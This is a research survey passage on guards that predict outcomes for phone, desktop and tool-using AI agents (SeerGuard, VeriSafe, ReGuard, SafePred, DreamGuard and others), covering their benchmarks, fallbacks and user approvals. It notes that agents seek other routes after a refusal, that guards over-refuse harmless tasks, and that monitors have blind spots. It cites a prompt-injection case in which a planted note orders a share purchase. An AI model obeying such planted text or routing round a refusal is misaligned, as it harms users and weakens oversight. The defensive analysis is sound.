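SeerGuard's T-shirt example labels the checkout click "unsafe" because Yu and colleagues generated the label before the instruction. They had GPT-4o write 10 safe and 10 unsafe actions for each of 100 apps, together with their consequences, labels and reasons. A second model then received the app and the action and wrote a suitable instruction, in this case the request for a T-shirt.

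The second model did not receive the label, so once the app and the action are known, the instruction reveals nothing more about it:

p(label | instruction, action, app) = p(label | action, app).

A guard trained on such examples can predict the labels without using the instruction. It learns that checkout buttons are dangerous, when it should learn to compare the purchase with the request. In another example with the same flaw, the user asks to link a new credit card to PayPal, and typing the card number is labeled "unsafe" because it could lead to fraud.

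These synthetic examples make up only about 8,000 of the 148,000 in the training set, but the rest don't show the model how a request can make a purchase acceptable either. The annotations for another 33,000 are based on a screen and an action, without the user's request. The 59,000 general safety examples have instructions but no actions on a phone, and the remaining 48,000 are questions about the next screen. SeerGuard's prompt does include the task when it runs, and the underlying model may have learned elsewhere to take the task into account. But the same prompt lists purchases and subscriptions as financial risks, with no exception for those the user requested.

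The label would be reasonable if it required confirmation before any spending, but SeerGuard has only two labels, and "unsafe" ends the task. A third label, "ask the user", would separate purchases that need confirmation from those that nobody should make. It would fit better on the button that places the order than on the checkout button.

Better training data would contain pairs with the same screen and action but different requests, so that a model could classify both correctly only by using the request. For example, placing the order would be safe after "Buy this T-shirt" and unsafe after "Find out what this T-shirt costs with delivery".

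### Explicit rules and model judgement

A guard can store the user's authorisation as explicit conditions on quantities such as the amount, the recipient and the number of items. For the T-shirt, these might be:

```
item = "white T-shirt"
number of items = 1
total, including delivery ≤ $50
delivery address = user's home address
new subscriptions = 0
```

Ordinary code can check these conditions against a predicted outcome and gives the same answer every time. *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard of this kind, VeriSafe Agent. A language model translates the user's request into logical rules before the task begins. The app then reports what each proposed action would change, and the guard checks that change against the rules. If the app has not yet shown a required value, the condition counts as false, so missing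 information can't satisfy a rule.

VeriSafe Agent verified actions with an accuracy of 94.3 to 98.33 per cent on 300 instructions in 18 apps. It does not need a learned world model because the apps supply the predictions, using code that developers have to add to each one. The guard applies its logic exactly, but if the model leaves out a condition when translating the instruction, the guard will enforce the wrong rule. A user could read a short list of conditions and correct it before the agent starts.

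The list can be incomplete even when the translation is faithful. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the request is to reserve a table at a certain restaurant before 7 p.m., and the resulting rule checks the restaurant's name, the date, the time and whether a table is available. A table for one at 11 a.m. would pass, even if the booking had a large no-show fee. Forbidding every permanent effect outside A would catch the fee, provided the prediction included it. It would not catch the wrong number of guests unless someone had made the party size a condition.

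A language model can judge an action against a policy written in ordinary words, such as "don't commit the user to costs they wouldn't expect". Such a policy covers the fee even if nobody thought of it in advance, but the model's verdict is uncertain. Yu and colleagues compared a rule-based check with GPT-5.1 on MobileRisk, a set of 102 unsafe and 102 safe phone tasks. Calculating from the published rates, the rules recognised 58 of the unsafe tasks and GPT-5.1 recognised 60. The rules wrongly flagged 42 safe tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.1. The model's advantage was therefore almost entirely in raising fewer false alarms, and it still missed about two in five unsafe tasks. Both checks judged complete recordings, which contain more information than a guard has before an action.

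Yu and colleagues conclude that fixed checks are insufficient for interfaces that change. They did not test rules written for a particular request, so their result is much weaker evidence against those.

Text that misleads the agent can also mislead a model judge. In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, a post in a note-taking app contains an instruction to buy 100 NVIDIA shares. The unmodified Qwen3-VL, acting as the guard, approved opening the trading app. A guard with an explicit spending limit of zero would have blocked the purchase itself, regardless of the post, as long as it predicted that the final tap would spend money.

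The two methods work best in different parts of the check. A language model can translate the request into conditions and extract the price from a predicted screen, while ordinary code compares the numbers. A model judge can then look for problems that the conditions omit. It can object to an action but cannot extend the user's authorisation. An unsafe action would have to pass both checks, but false alarms would be more common because either check can stop a safe action. If only the judge objects, the agent should therefore normally ask the user instead of ending the task.

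## What happens when an action is rejected

When stopping is unsafe, a guard that rejects an action must supply another. ReGuard, a "recovery guardrail" built by Pandya and colleagues, supplies a safe action with each rejection. A single round of training teaches it both which actions to reject and what to do instead.

### ReGuard's value function

The training starts from a failure margin m(s), which is positive in permitted states and negative in failures. For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total. The safety value function V then gives the smallest margin the system will ever have if the agent does its best to avoid failure:

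V(z) = max_π min_{t≥0} m(s_t),

where π is a way of choosing actions and z is an encoding of what the agent has observed so far. If V(z) is 0 or more, some way of acting avoids failure forever.

The vehicle driving towards a wall at position 10 has a margin of 10 − p, where p is its position. At position 3 the margin is 7 at any speed. But full braking from there would stop the vehicle at 9 if its speed is 3 and at 13 if its speed is 4, so the values of these two states are 1 and −3.

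Nobody could find V by trying every policy. The Bellman equation breaks the problem into single steps:

Q(z, a) = min{m(s′), V(z′)},  V(z) = max_a Q(z, a),

where s′ and z′ are what follows action a. An action is worth the next margin or the best value achievable afterwards, whichever is lower. At (0, 3), coasting has a Q of min{7, 1} = 1 and accelerating has a Q of min{7, −3} = −3. A check of the next margin alone would find 7 in both cases.

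Standard reinforcement learning solves such equations by updating a guess over and over, but for this equation the guesses need not converge to one answer. Pandya and colleagues therefore use a time-discounted version:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)m(s′) + γ min{m(s′), max_{a′} Q(z′, a′)},

with γ = 0.99. Every update now brings two different guesses closer together, so they converge. The price is some optimism about distant failures. If the margin is 7 until an unavoidable failure and −3 from then on, the discounted value is positive when the failure is 40 steps away. That matters for delayed harm such as the broken Python installation, where a long stretch of normal operation comes first.

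The trained Q serves as the monitor and defines the fallback policy. If Q is positive for the agent's proposed action, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard takes the action with the highest Q. Unlike Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter, it does no planning at this point and has no separate world model. It relies instead on training, which took 150 hours on one graphics card for the shopping version.

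### Eight shopping carts

In the shopping test, a simulated cart holds up to ten items, and the agent can remove at most five before checkout. The total then has to be within $50. Consider a smaller cart with items at $45, $30, $25 and $10, and only two removals left:

| First removal | Total afterwards | Lowest possible total at checkout | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | $65 | $35 | 15 |
| $30 | $80 | $35 | 15 |
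| $25 | $85 | $40 | 10 |
| $10 | $100 | $55 | −5 |

All four removals lower the total and none completes the purchase, so a one-step check has no reason to object to any of them. Removing the $10 item nevertheless makes failure certain. (The table counts the margin only at checkout. If it counted at every step, as in the general formula, a cart that started above $50 would have failed before the agent did anything.)

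ReGuard kept the final total within budget for seven of the eight starting carts (87.5 per cent), as did GPT-4o without any special training. The small Llama model on which ReGuard is based did so for five (62.5 per cent). With so few carts, the two-cart improvement could easily be luck. A 95 per cent confidence interval for seven successes out of eight runs from about 47 to nearly 100 per cent. ReGuard made every decision in this test, so the test covered the fallback policy but not the switching rule.

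Pandya and colleagues suggest a reason for the tie with GPT-4o: large models may already know how to recover in situations that are common on the web. If so, a guard might need special training mainly to recognise when recovery is necessary.

### Why a one-step monitor is late

The driving test is larger and does cover the switching. The car moves at a constant 10 metres per second, has a turning radius of 12 metres and receives a new steering instruction every 5 metres. The obstacles have a radius of 10 metres. These figures imply that a car heading for the centre of an obstacle must start turning about 8.4 metres from its edge. A monitor that predicts only whether the next instruction will cause a crash raises no alarm until the car is within 5 metres of the edge.

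This is why the one-step monitor failed even when paired with a good recovery policy. Driving alone, ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3 per cent of runs, slightly less often than that policy. But as a guard for three other models, ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three, because its monitor stepped in while its fallback could still work. Pairing the one-step monitor with a plain stop produced the fewest crashes, but only because stopping ended the simulation. The agents reached the goal no more often than without a guard.

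ReGuard's monitor still overestimated the fallback's ability to keep the car safe after a proposed action. It was correct 99 per cent of the time when the fallback could keep the car safe, but only 56 per cent of the time when it could not. A guard against irreversible actions would do better to underestimate its fallback.

Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and name two other limits. First, training needs a simulator that reliably reports whether a failure occurred, and many kinds of agent lack one. A shop's cart total is easy to simulate, but for a bank transfer the simulator would have to reproduce what the bank does afterwards. Second, each ReGuard is trained for one fixed definition of failure, but the outcomes an app's guard must forbid change with every request.

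### Fallbacks in an app

Without a trained policy, a guard can choose from the recovery options that apps already offer. Before it approves an action, the guard has to confirm that each option would work from the state the action would produce.

| Fallback | When it is a valid backup plan |
|---|---|
| Stop | The state is already in the terminal safe set S |
| Go back | The steps since the earlier screen changed nothing except the view or unsaved input |
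| Cancel | The agent can reach the button in time, and cancelling does no harm of its own |
| Restore a snapshot | The snapshot covers everything that changed, and nobody outside has acted on the change |
| Compensate | A known action repairs the effect, and the user has accepted any remaining loss |
| Hand over to the user | The app stays safe until the user responds, and the user can still prevent the harm |

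Going back is the easiest of these options to overrate. Zhai and colleagues distinguish what the agent knows from the state of the world. Developers can always roll back the agent's knowledge by cutting the end off its context, but they can only partly roll back the world. If they remove a mistaken click from the context, the agent still has to deal with what the click did. Conversely, *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that after an earlier state is restored, the agent's notes may describe a state that no longer exists.

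*AgentRewind* (2026) avoids the mismatch by restoring the agent's context and environment together, while keeping a memory of what went wrong. This requires an environment that can be snapshotted, such as a virtual machine, so it can't restore the bank's server.

Restoring a snapshot can also undo changes that should be kept. If an agent resets a phone to its state ten minutes ago, a photo the user took five minutes ago disappears, so the fallback causes the kind of loss it should prevent. *EvoUndo* (2026) measured this on 300 tasks where an agent had to undo one change to its own software and keep a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time. Restoring only the values the first change had touched always worked if the later change affected a different part, but worked only 53 per cent of the time if both changes affected the same part.

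An agent restored from a snapshot may also repeat what it did before, including a payment that went through the first time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes several systems that address this, one of which logs irreversible effects and checks the log after every restoration. An attack that exploits restoration can also revive an approval that the agent has already used. A guard therefore has to store its record of approvals and losses outside the snapshot. If the record were restored along with everything else, the guard would treat a deleted photo as still there and $50 already spent as still available.

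Compensation is usually the only option for changes on somebody else's server. Database designers have used it since the 1980s in the saga pattern, which splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each step with a second action that counteracts it. *Planarian* (2026) combines compensation with snapshots. It saves the local files and processes, records a compensating action for each remote change, and uses both to roll back. This works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed. Few agent systems attempt any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

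### Rollback across apps

*Task-State Governance* applies compensation to graphical interfaces, where one task often changes several apps. In its example, a briefing moves by a day, so the calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking has to stay as it is. For each item, the prototype, TaskVM, shows the user the intended value, what must not change, and what the app currently displays.

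When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM first shows a preview of what it can restore. It locks finalised payments and deleted account archives and labels them as impossible to restore. It then works through its history of completed actions, reversing some with ordinary gestures, such as clearing a checkbox, and compensating for others, for example by sending a cancellation notice.

In an automated test, TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that required it. Two ordinary agents, tested in 3 and 5 such trials, never restored it because neither had a command to do so. Six trials are too few for a reliable rate, but a guard shouldn't approve a risky action by counting on a recovery that failed in two of them. In a separate stress test, TaskVM passed 17 of 18 cases. The one failure was also a rollback, which was mistimed because of a race between a signing window and the confirming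 gesture.

In a study with 37 participants, 11 used rollback in TaskVM, mostly in tasks that did not ask for it, compared with 2 in a chat interface. This suggests that people want the feature. Participants also felt more in control with TaskVM. But the study replayed recorded runs, so it could not test whether recovery worked, and participants' corrections were right only about half the time with either interface.

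### Asking the user

When the agent hands over to the user, its fallback policy is to wait and proceed only if the user approves. Waiting is safe only if the current state is in S, so it is better to ask before the risky tap. If the agent asks only after it has started a free trial, a user who doesn't answer is charged $120.

OpenAI, in guidance for developers as of 5 December 2026, sorts actions by how much say the user must have:

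- **The user takes over** for the last step of changing a password, or for getting past a browser's security warning.
- **The agent asks immediately before acting** when it deletes data, confirms a financial transaction, or sends or submits anything on the user's behalf.
- **Approval in the original request is enough** for logging in to a site the user named, uploading files, or moving and renaming them.

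Under these rules, an agent told to "delete last month's screenshots" still has to ask when it reaches the delete button. The rule on submissions would have covered the false tip in Philadelphia. However, one entry on the most lenient list looks risky. It lets an agent with advance approval accept a third party's "are you sure?" warning, which can be the only sign that a step is permanent. If that step is a deletion, the rule on deletions should still apply, but only if the agent or the developer's code recognises it as one.

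OpenAI leaves enforcement to the developer, whose software has to stop the action. If the user declines, that software also has to report to the model what has and hasn't run.

Anthropic sets stricter limits on Claude in Chrome, its browser agent. One version of its permissions guide lists purchases, trades and permanent file deletion among the actions Claude cannot take, so users have to do them. Users can also choose how often Claude asks for approval. According to Anthropic, Claude asks before each action in manual mode. In automatic mode, the default in one of its side panels, a check screens each action and blocks those that look unsafe.

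All of this depends on people reading the requests, and the available evidence suggests that many don't. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Three said that they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said that they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. The sample is small and relies on what people say about themselves. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't convey what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

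The second problem is easier to fix. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. A guard that predicts outcomes could show the outcome instead: "This permanently deletes 212 photos, 40 of which have no backup." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should indicate whether the user could recover from the action, with stronger warnings when recovery is difficult. It also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than trust, so a guard shouldn't treat a run of quick approvals as evidence that the user wants the next action.

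Even a well-written request may not get the right response. In another of Pandya and colleagues' driving tests, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver. The car reached its goal in 84.9 per cent of runs when the driver had no particular attitude to advice, and in 53.3 per cent when the driver followed advice only if it sounded urgent.

The guard's proof does not count a careless approval as a failure. Approving a loss adds it to the authorised set, so the app remains "safe" by definition even though the photos are deleted. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the user's attention when approving, which is a strong reason to ask rarely. Waghmare and Sufi's guard averaged more than one question per harmless run, which is probably too often for most people to keep reading them.

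*Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents look for another route after a refusal. The guard should therefore record which effect the user refused, so that the refusal still applies if the agent tries to reach the same effect through a different menu.

### Delaying the commitment

A guard can often avoid needing an undo by splitting an irreversible action into two parts, a preparation that the agent can reverse and a commitment that comes later. Writing an email and sending it are already separate in this way. The delay is useful for safety only if the guard knows what happens when nobody does anything:

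| Delayed action | If nobody acts | In the terminal safe set? |
|---|---|---|
| Email saved as a draft | It stays a draft | Yes |
| Unpaid reservation that expires | The reservation lapses | Yes |
| Email scheduled for 9 a.m. | The app sends it | No |
| File in a trash folder that empties after 30 days | The app deletes it | No |

For the draft and the reservation, the terminal policy is to wait. Both add a state near the end of the task where the agent can stop safely. For example, an agent that previously had to go from an empty form to a sent one in a single dangerous step can now stop just before sending.

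The scheduled email and the trash folder allow recovery only for a limited time. If cancelling takes k steps and each step takes τ seconds, it must start at least kτ seconds before the deadline. Until then a backup plan exists, as it does for the free trial that the user can cancel online, but somebody has to carry it out. For an agent that may crash or lose its connection, a draft is much safer than a scheduled message, even though both are unsent and can be deleted with one tap.

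Moving a file to the trash folder is reversible for only 30 days. If the user has not approved losing the file, the guard has to restore it or obtain approval within that time.

If an app has no drafts, the guard can create a delay by withholding the last tap. The agent fills in the form, the guard stops it at "Submit", and the completed form waits for the user. Asking at this point, rather than at the start of the task, lets the user see the actual price, recipient and date. OpenAI similarly advises developers to let the agent finish all safe work before it asks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a related mechanism for software tools. A separate service rejects outdated proposals at the moment of commitment and sends the rest through an outbox that won't deliver the same effect twice.

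Delaying an action can also cause harm. The theatre seat may sell while the form waits, and missing a court deadline because nobody approved the filing can be as harmful as submitting a wrong one. If a delayed message is sent automatically when the delay ends, the delay helps only if somebody checks the message in time. The false tip went unnoticed for weeks, so holding it in an outbox for an hour would not have stopped it. If sending it had required a person's approval, it would have remained a draft and never reached the police, because nobody was checking.

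## Guards built on predicted outcomes and how they performed

Users who see too many approval requests stop reading them, so a guard has to handle most actions without asking. In 2026, several research groups built guards that try to do this by predicting an action's outcome, and nearly all of the groups report large gains in safety. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the predictions, because most of these guards also block actions, and some give advice or make the agent replan. These measures can make an agent safer even without predictions.

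### SafePred's two predictions

SafePred, which Chen and colleagues built for agents on desktops and websites, checks actions against written policies. A language model extracts the policies from safety documents and merges duplicates. Chen and colleagues added a general policy that every action must help with the user's task.

For each proposed action, a language model acting as the world model receives:

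- the current screen, as an accessibility tree
- the proposed action
- the user's task
- the policies
- up to seven recent steps
- the agent's current plan

The world model writes a short-term and a long-term prediction in ordinary words. The short-term prediction describes how the screen will change, for example that a dialog will open. The long-term prediction describes whether the action will bring the task closer to completion, put an obstacle in the way or do something irreversible. This long-term prediction resembles an expert's judgement. The world model doesn't simulate the screens in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable when the environment can change or an attacker can interfere at any step.

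The same model then lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score r. If r is at most a threshold τ, the agent may act. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and a suggestion, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts. The published algorithm does not specify what happens when the attempts run out.

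In one test, an agent was about to enter the placeholder "password" as the administrator password for a script. The world model predicted that the password could later appear in logs or shared code. After the warning, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for a person to type it.

The risk score in SafePred depends only on the violated policies, which is a weakness in a guard against irreversible actions. SafePred's prompt includes a question about whether an action could cause irreversible changes, such as deleting a file, but a "yes" raises the score only if a policy forbids the change.

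The general policy can also make stopping count as a risk. In one published example, the agent is indenting code when a message planted on the screen tells it to stop at once. The agent gives up, and SafePred gives this decision a risk score of 0.8 and tells the agent to continue. That is a sensible response to an attack meant to halt the agent, but stopping is usually the safest fallback in an app, and a guard that penalises it will sometimes push an agent to act when it should wait.

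### How much the long-term prediction adds

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on 100 tasks from OS-Harm and on WASP. The OS-Harm tasks use desktop programs such as LibreOffice and Thunderbird. WASP tests web agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads. A language model judged whether each run complied with the policies. The table gives the percentage of runs that complied and the percentage of tasks that the agent completed.

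| Guard | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: complied | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| Safety prompt only | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred had the best score in every column. But HarmonyGuard, a reactive guard that also gives the agent feedback, achieved most of SafePred's compliance gain on WASP, and a paragraph of safety advice in the agent's prompt achieved two thirds of SafePred's gain on OS-Harm.

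The large gain on WASP is also weak evidence about delayed harm, since Chen and colleagues class all of its attacks as short-term risks. To study long-term risks, they picked 44 OS-Harm tasks, using criteria such as whether an action makes later problems harder to detect or human review harder to do. The tasks include deleting slides, partitioning a disk and sending a confidential spreadsheet. Judging by their names, the 44 consist of 22 tasks in two versions each.

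On these 44 tasks, SafePred raised compliance from 93.2 to 100 per cent, a gain of three tasks. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term prediction, compliance fell back to about 93 per cent. This is consistent with the prediction working, but a difference of three tasks is very weak evidence. The agent given the safety prompt also reached 100 per cent compliance, but it completed only one of the 44 tasks.

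With SafePred, the agent completed 11 of the 44 long-term tasks (25 per cent), compared with 10 tasks without a guard. The published rate for SafePred on these tasks is 35 per cent, which must be a mistake because 35 per cent of 44 is not a whole number. It is the rate for all 100 tasks, of which the agent completed 35. Of those, 24 were short-term, which leaves 11 long-term.

Chen and colleagues also had several guards label each step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred labelled 90.6 per cent of the steps correctly and HarmonyGuard 89.5 per cent. A general-purpose safety model that classifies text by a given policy scored 89.4 per cent and raised fewer false alarms than either. Predicting outcomes barely improved the verdicts, so SafePred's much higher completion rate on WASP probably comes more from the advice and replanning that follow a rejection.

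The guard nearly doubled the tokens used per task and tripled the average running time. A smaller version with an 8-billion-parameter world model reached 94 per cent compliance on OS-Harm, slightly less than the safety prompt, but its agent completed more tasks than the agent given the prompt.

Other researchers got much worse results from SafePred. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four benchmarks in which agents call software tools by name, and it detected between 14.7 and 37.5 per cent of the unsafe runs. On two of the benchmarks, it flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones (44.4 against 37.0 per cent on one, and 30.8 against 14.7 per cent on the other). The comparison may be unfair, because *DreamGuard* presents a competing guard and SafePred was designed for agents that work with screens. Detecting unsafe runs is also a different measure from keeping an agent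 compliant. Even so, SafePred did badly enough on these new tasks that it needs testing in the apps it is meant to protect before anyone relies on its published scores.

### What SeerGuard's protection costs

SeerGuard first screens the user's instruction to a phone agent for openly harmful requests. It then predicts the outcome of each action the agent proposes, one step ahead, and ends the task at the first "unsafe" label.

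Yu and colleagues tested it on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. They give most of the results as composite scores. Their risk-cost score, for instance, is

αH + (1 − α)L,

where H is the share of high-risk tasks that the agent completed, L is the share of low-risk tasks that it refused, and α sets how much more the harmful completions count. Since the scores are available for several values of α, we can recover H and L. An agent running on GPT-5.1 without a guard scored 0.301 for α = 0.8 and 0.192 for α = 0.5:

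0.8H + 0.2L = 0.301
0.5H + 0.5L = 0.192

The solution is H ≈ 0.37 and L ≈ 0.01. A second composite score gives the other two rates in the same way. The table shows the percentages without and with SeerGuard.

| Agent | High-risk completed | High-risk refused | Low-risk completed | Low-risk refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37 → 13 | 49 → 69 | 92 → 65 | 1 → 22 |
| Gemini-3.1 | 46 → 16 | 49 → 79 | 93 → 69 | 0 → 26 |
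| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43 → 13 | 13 → 66 | 42 → 34 | 0 → 17 |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions with every agent. It also stopped the GPT-5.1 agent from completing 27 of the 100 low-risk tasks.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common high-risk tasks are. They are the majority in the benchmark, but most of what people ask a phone to do is harmless. If one task in a hundred were high-risk and these rates held, SeerGuard would stop the GPT-5.1 agent from completing more than 100 harmless tasks for each harmful one it prevented. That may be acceptable if the harm is an emptied bank account, but for most other mistakes, users would probably switch the guard off.

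Nearly all of the protection comes from checking actions. With the Qwen agent, screening instructions alone reduced the share of high-risk tasks completed from 43 to 38 per cent, while checking actions alone reduced it to 13 per cent. This fits the benchmark, where only 14 of the 150 high-risk tasks have an instruction that is dangerous in itself. The other tasks look harmless until the agent reaches a particular screen.

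These comparisons are quite noisy. Adding the instruction stage can only increase refusals, yet the Qwen agent completed more low-risk tasks with both stages (34 per cent) than with the action check alone (22 per cent). Differences of about 12 points can therefore arise by chance or from some detail of the set-up.

Yu and colleagues also ran SeerGuard with the original Qwen model in place of their trained world model. The agent completed 14 per cent of high-risk tasks, almost the same as with the trained model, but it refused 29 per cent of low-risk tasks, up from 17 per cent. Training the world model on next screens and safety labels seems to have mainly reduced false alarms.

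On MobileRisk, the trained model had a precision of 0.664 and a recall of 0.794. That means it recognised 81 of the 102 unsafe tasks, more than GPT-5.1 did, but wrongly flagged 41 of the 102 safe ones.

MobileRisk also measures how accurately a guard identifies the first unsafe step in each unsafe task. A guard scores 1 for naming the exact step and 0 for being five or more steps off. SeerGuard's model averaged 0.361, the best result in the comparison. An alarm one step late gets the same score as an alarm one step early, so the score can't show how often the guard would have been in time to prevent an irreversible action.

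SeerGuard took about 1.7 seconds to check each action, but it ended enough tasks early that the average Qwen run was slightly shorter than without it.

### Removing tools, summarising the future and tracking risk

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that runs on a server supplying tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between AI models and outside software. The paper defines a state as unsafe if it is a failure or if every available action leads to an unsafe state. This definition covers whether the agent could still avoid harm after an action, which SafePred and SeerGuard do not check. By this definition, the braking vehicle is already unsafe at position 3 with speed 4.

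Wang and colleagues also state that from any state outside the unsafe set, some action is certain to avoid that set. This claim, their counterpart to recursive feasibility, holds when each action has only one possible outcome but fails when outcomes are random. If every action from a state leads to failure with probability one half, the state does not count as unsafe, because failure is not certain, but no action is certain to avoid failure.

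In practice, SafeMCP uses a trained language model instead of calculating the unsafe set. The model predicts the state after a tool call and labels it safe, critical or unsafe. The guard blocks calls that it predicts will lead to unsafe states. It also works out which tools would be dangerous in the next state and removes them before the agent chooses again, so the agent has fewer chances to propose a call that the guard has to reject. In an app, the equivalent would be to hide "Empty trash" while leaving "Restore" available.

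On ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools, SafeMCP raised a GPT-4o agent's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99, while its usefulness score fell from 0.25 to 0.22. The safety gain is large, but Wang and colleagues built their training data with tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, and they tested SafeMCP on both benchmarks. Learning to predict how tools change the environment helped, at least with familiar tools. Without that training, the score for harmful behaviour on AgentHarm rose from 0.19 to 0.26.

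*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for prediction. Its guard, Vanguard, reads the run so far, summarizes what will probably happen next, and uses that summary to judge safety. Training rewarded summaries both for matching what actually happened next and for helping the guard reach the right verdict. An accurate summary that was irrelevant to safety therefore received a smaller reward than one that mentioned the dangerous step.

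On LPS-Bench, which tests how safely computer-use agents plan long tasks, unsafe outcomes fell from 84.2 per cent without a guard to 7.5 per cent with Vanguard. The best competing guard reached 32.3 per cent. Xiong and colleagues then tested what the summaries contribute, averaging over three benchmarks:

| Version of the guard | Attacks or unsafe outcomes, per cent |
|---|---|
| Trained without forecasting | 14.9 |
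| Trained with forecasting, no summary when judging | 12.3 |
| Full Vanguard | 7.2 |
| Given a summary of the real future | 5.2 |

Forecasting halved the failures, and the agent also completed more harmless tasks on the one benchmark that measures them. But the failure rate was still 5.2 per cent when a summary of what actually happened next replaced the forecast, so some of the remaining failures come from misjudging a correctly predicted outcome.

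Vanguard also works well only when it has most of a run to analyse. When Xiong and colleagues gave it only the first quarter, the average failure rate was 28.0 per cent. It would often miss an irreversible action in that first quarter.

DreamGuard is the fastest of these guards because it writes no text when it checks an action. It condenses the run so far into a row of numbers, which it updates after every step. It uses the proposed action to predict the next row, then calculates two scores from that prediction. One estimates whether the action is dangerous now. The other rises when a series of harmless-looking steps is heading towards danger, as when an agent finds an internal file, copies it to a shared folder and then creates a public link. DreamGuard passes, holds or blocks the action depending on the scores.

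Lin and colleagues measured an average of 25 milliseconds per check for DreamGuard, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred. On the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard detected 96.3 per cent of the unsafe runs in a held-out test set and wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of the safe ones. On the other three benchmarks, it detected 74 to 77 per cent of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 10 to 29 per cent of safe ones. DreamGuard sets its thresholds using only safe runs, which limits false alarms on similar runs but does not limit how many unsafe runs it misses.

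Predicting the next state helped DreamGuard mainly by reducing false alarms, as training did for SeerGuard. In one test, a version of DreamGuard that scored only the current state detected nearly as many unsafe runs as the full version, but it wrongly flagged 25.4 per cent of safe runs, compared with the full version's 9.8 per cent.

### Does more prediction make an agent safer?

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues separated the parts that these evaluations combine. The agent worked under one of three arrangements: it had no outside prediction, it could consult a world model at any time, or a guard checked its actions and returned rejected ones for revision. The predictions followed SafePred's format.

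The study used two environments, neither of which is a GUI app. In HarnessAudit, agents do office work by calling tools, under rules about which tools and data they may use. IS-Bench is a simulated household with tasks such as cleaning a fan. The study therefore tests what an agent does with a prediction, but not how well a world model reads or predicts screens.

The table shows the HarnessAudit results for four agent models. Each cell gives the score for following the rules, then the score for completing the task, both out of 100.

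| Agent model | No prediction | Optional prediction | Mandatory check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The mandatory check made all four agents safer in these workflows, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Optional prediction made two agents slightly safer and two slightly less safe. An obvious reason is that the agents consulted the world model in only 25 to 47 per cent of runs. When they did, they changed the next action about nine times in ten, but by the study's count this replaced an unsafe action with a safe one in at most one in five cases.

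In the household, the mandatory check raised Gemini's share of safely completed tasks from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent and lowered the share for the other three agents by 0.6, 1.5 and 7.1 points. Most of these differences are too small to mean much. GPT-5.6-Terra's share was 5.5 points lower with the optional world model than without it, although the agent never consulted the model there. Since it received no predictions, the difference must be due to chance or the mere mention of the tool.

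The effect on token use was much clearer. In the office workflows, the mandatory check used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as no prediction, about 850,000 instead of 135,000. In the household, it used 3.2 times as many. Much of this comes from resending the history and the rules to the world model for every proposal, and from the agent's revisions.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, with seven models and recorded runs. Each model had to predict whether the proposed action and later actions in the run would be risky, up to the sixth action in the workflow runs and the third in the household runs. For several models, the share of real risks they recognised fell sharply after the first action, while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay high when a model misses risks because most actions are harmless. If 5 per cent of actions are risky, a model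 that never raises an alarm is right 95 per cent of the time.

This result weakens the case for guards that need to recognise delayed harm. It matters less for guards that check backup plans, because the models in this test had to predict the agent's next actions as well as their results. A guard checking a backup plan already knows the actions and has to predict only their results.

### False explanations and real outcomes

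Zhao and colleagues tested whether the guard depends on correct predictions by altering its explanations in the office workflows with three of the agent models. They deleted the explanations, replaced them with unrelated text or damaged the important words. With Qwen, unrelated text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM also became safer under all three changes, while its task completion fell. Gemini got worse on both measures.

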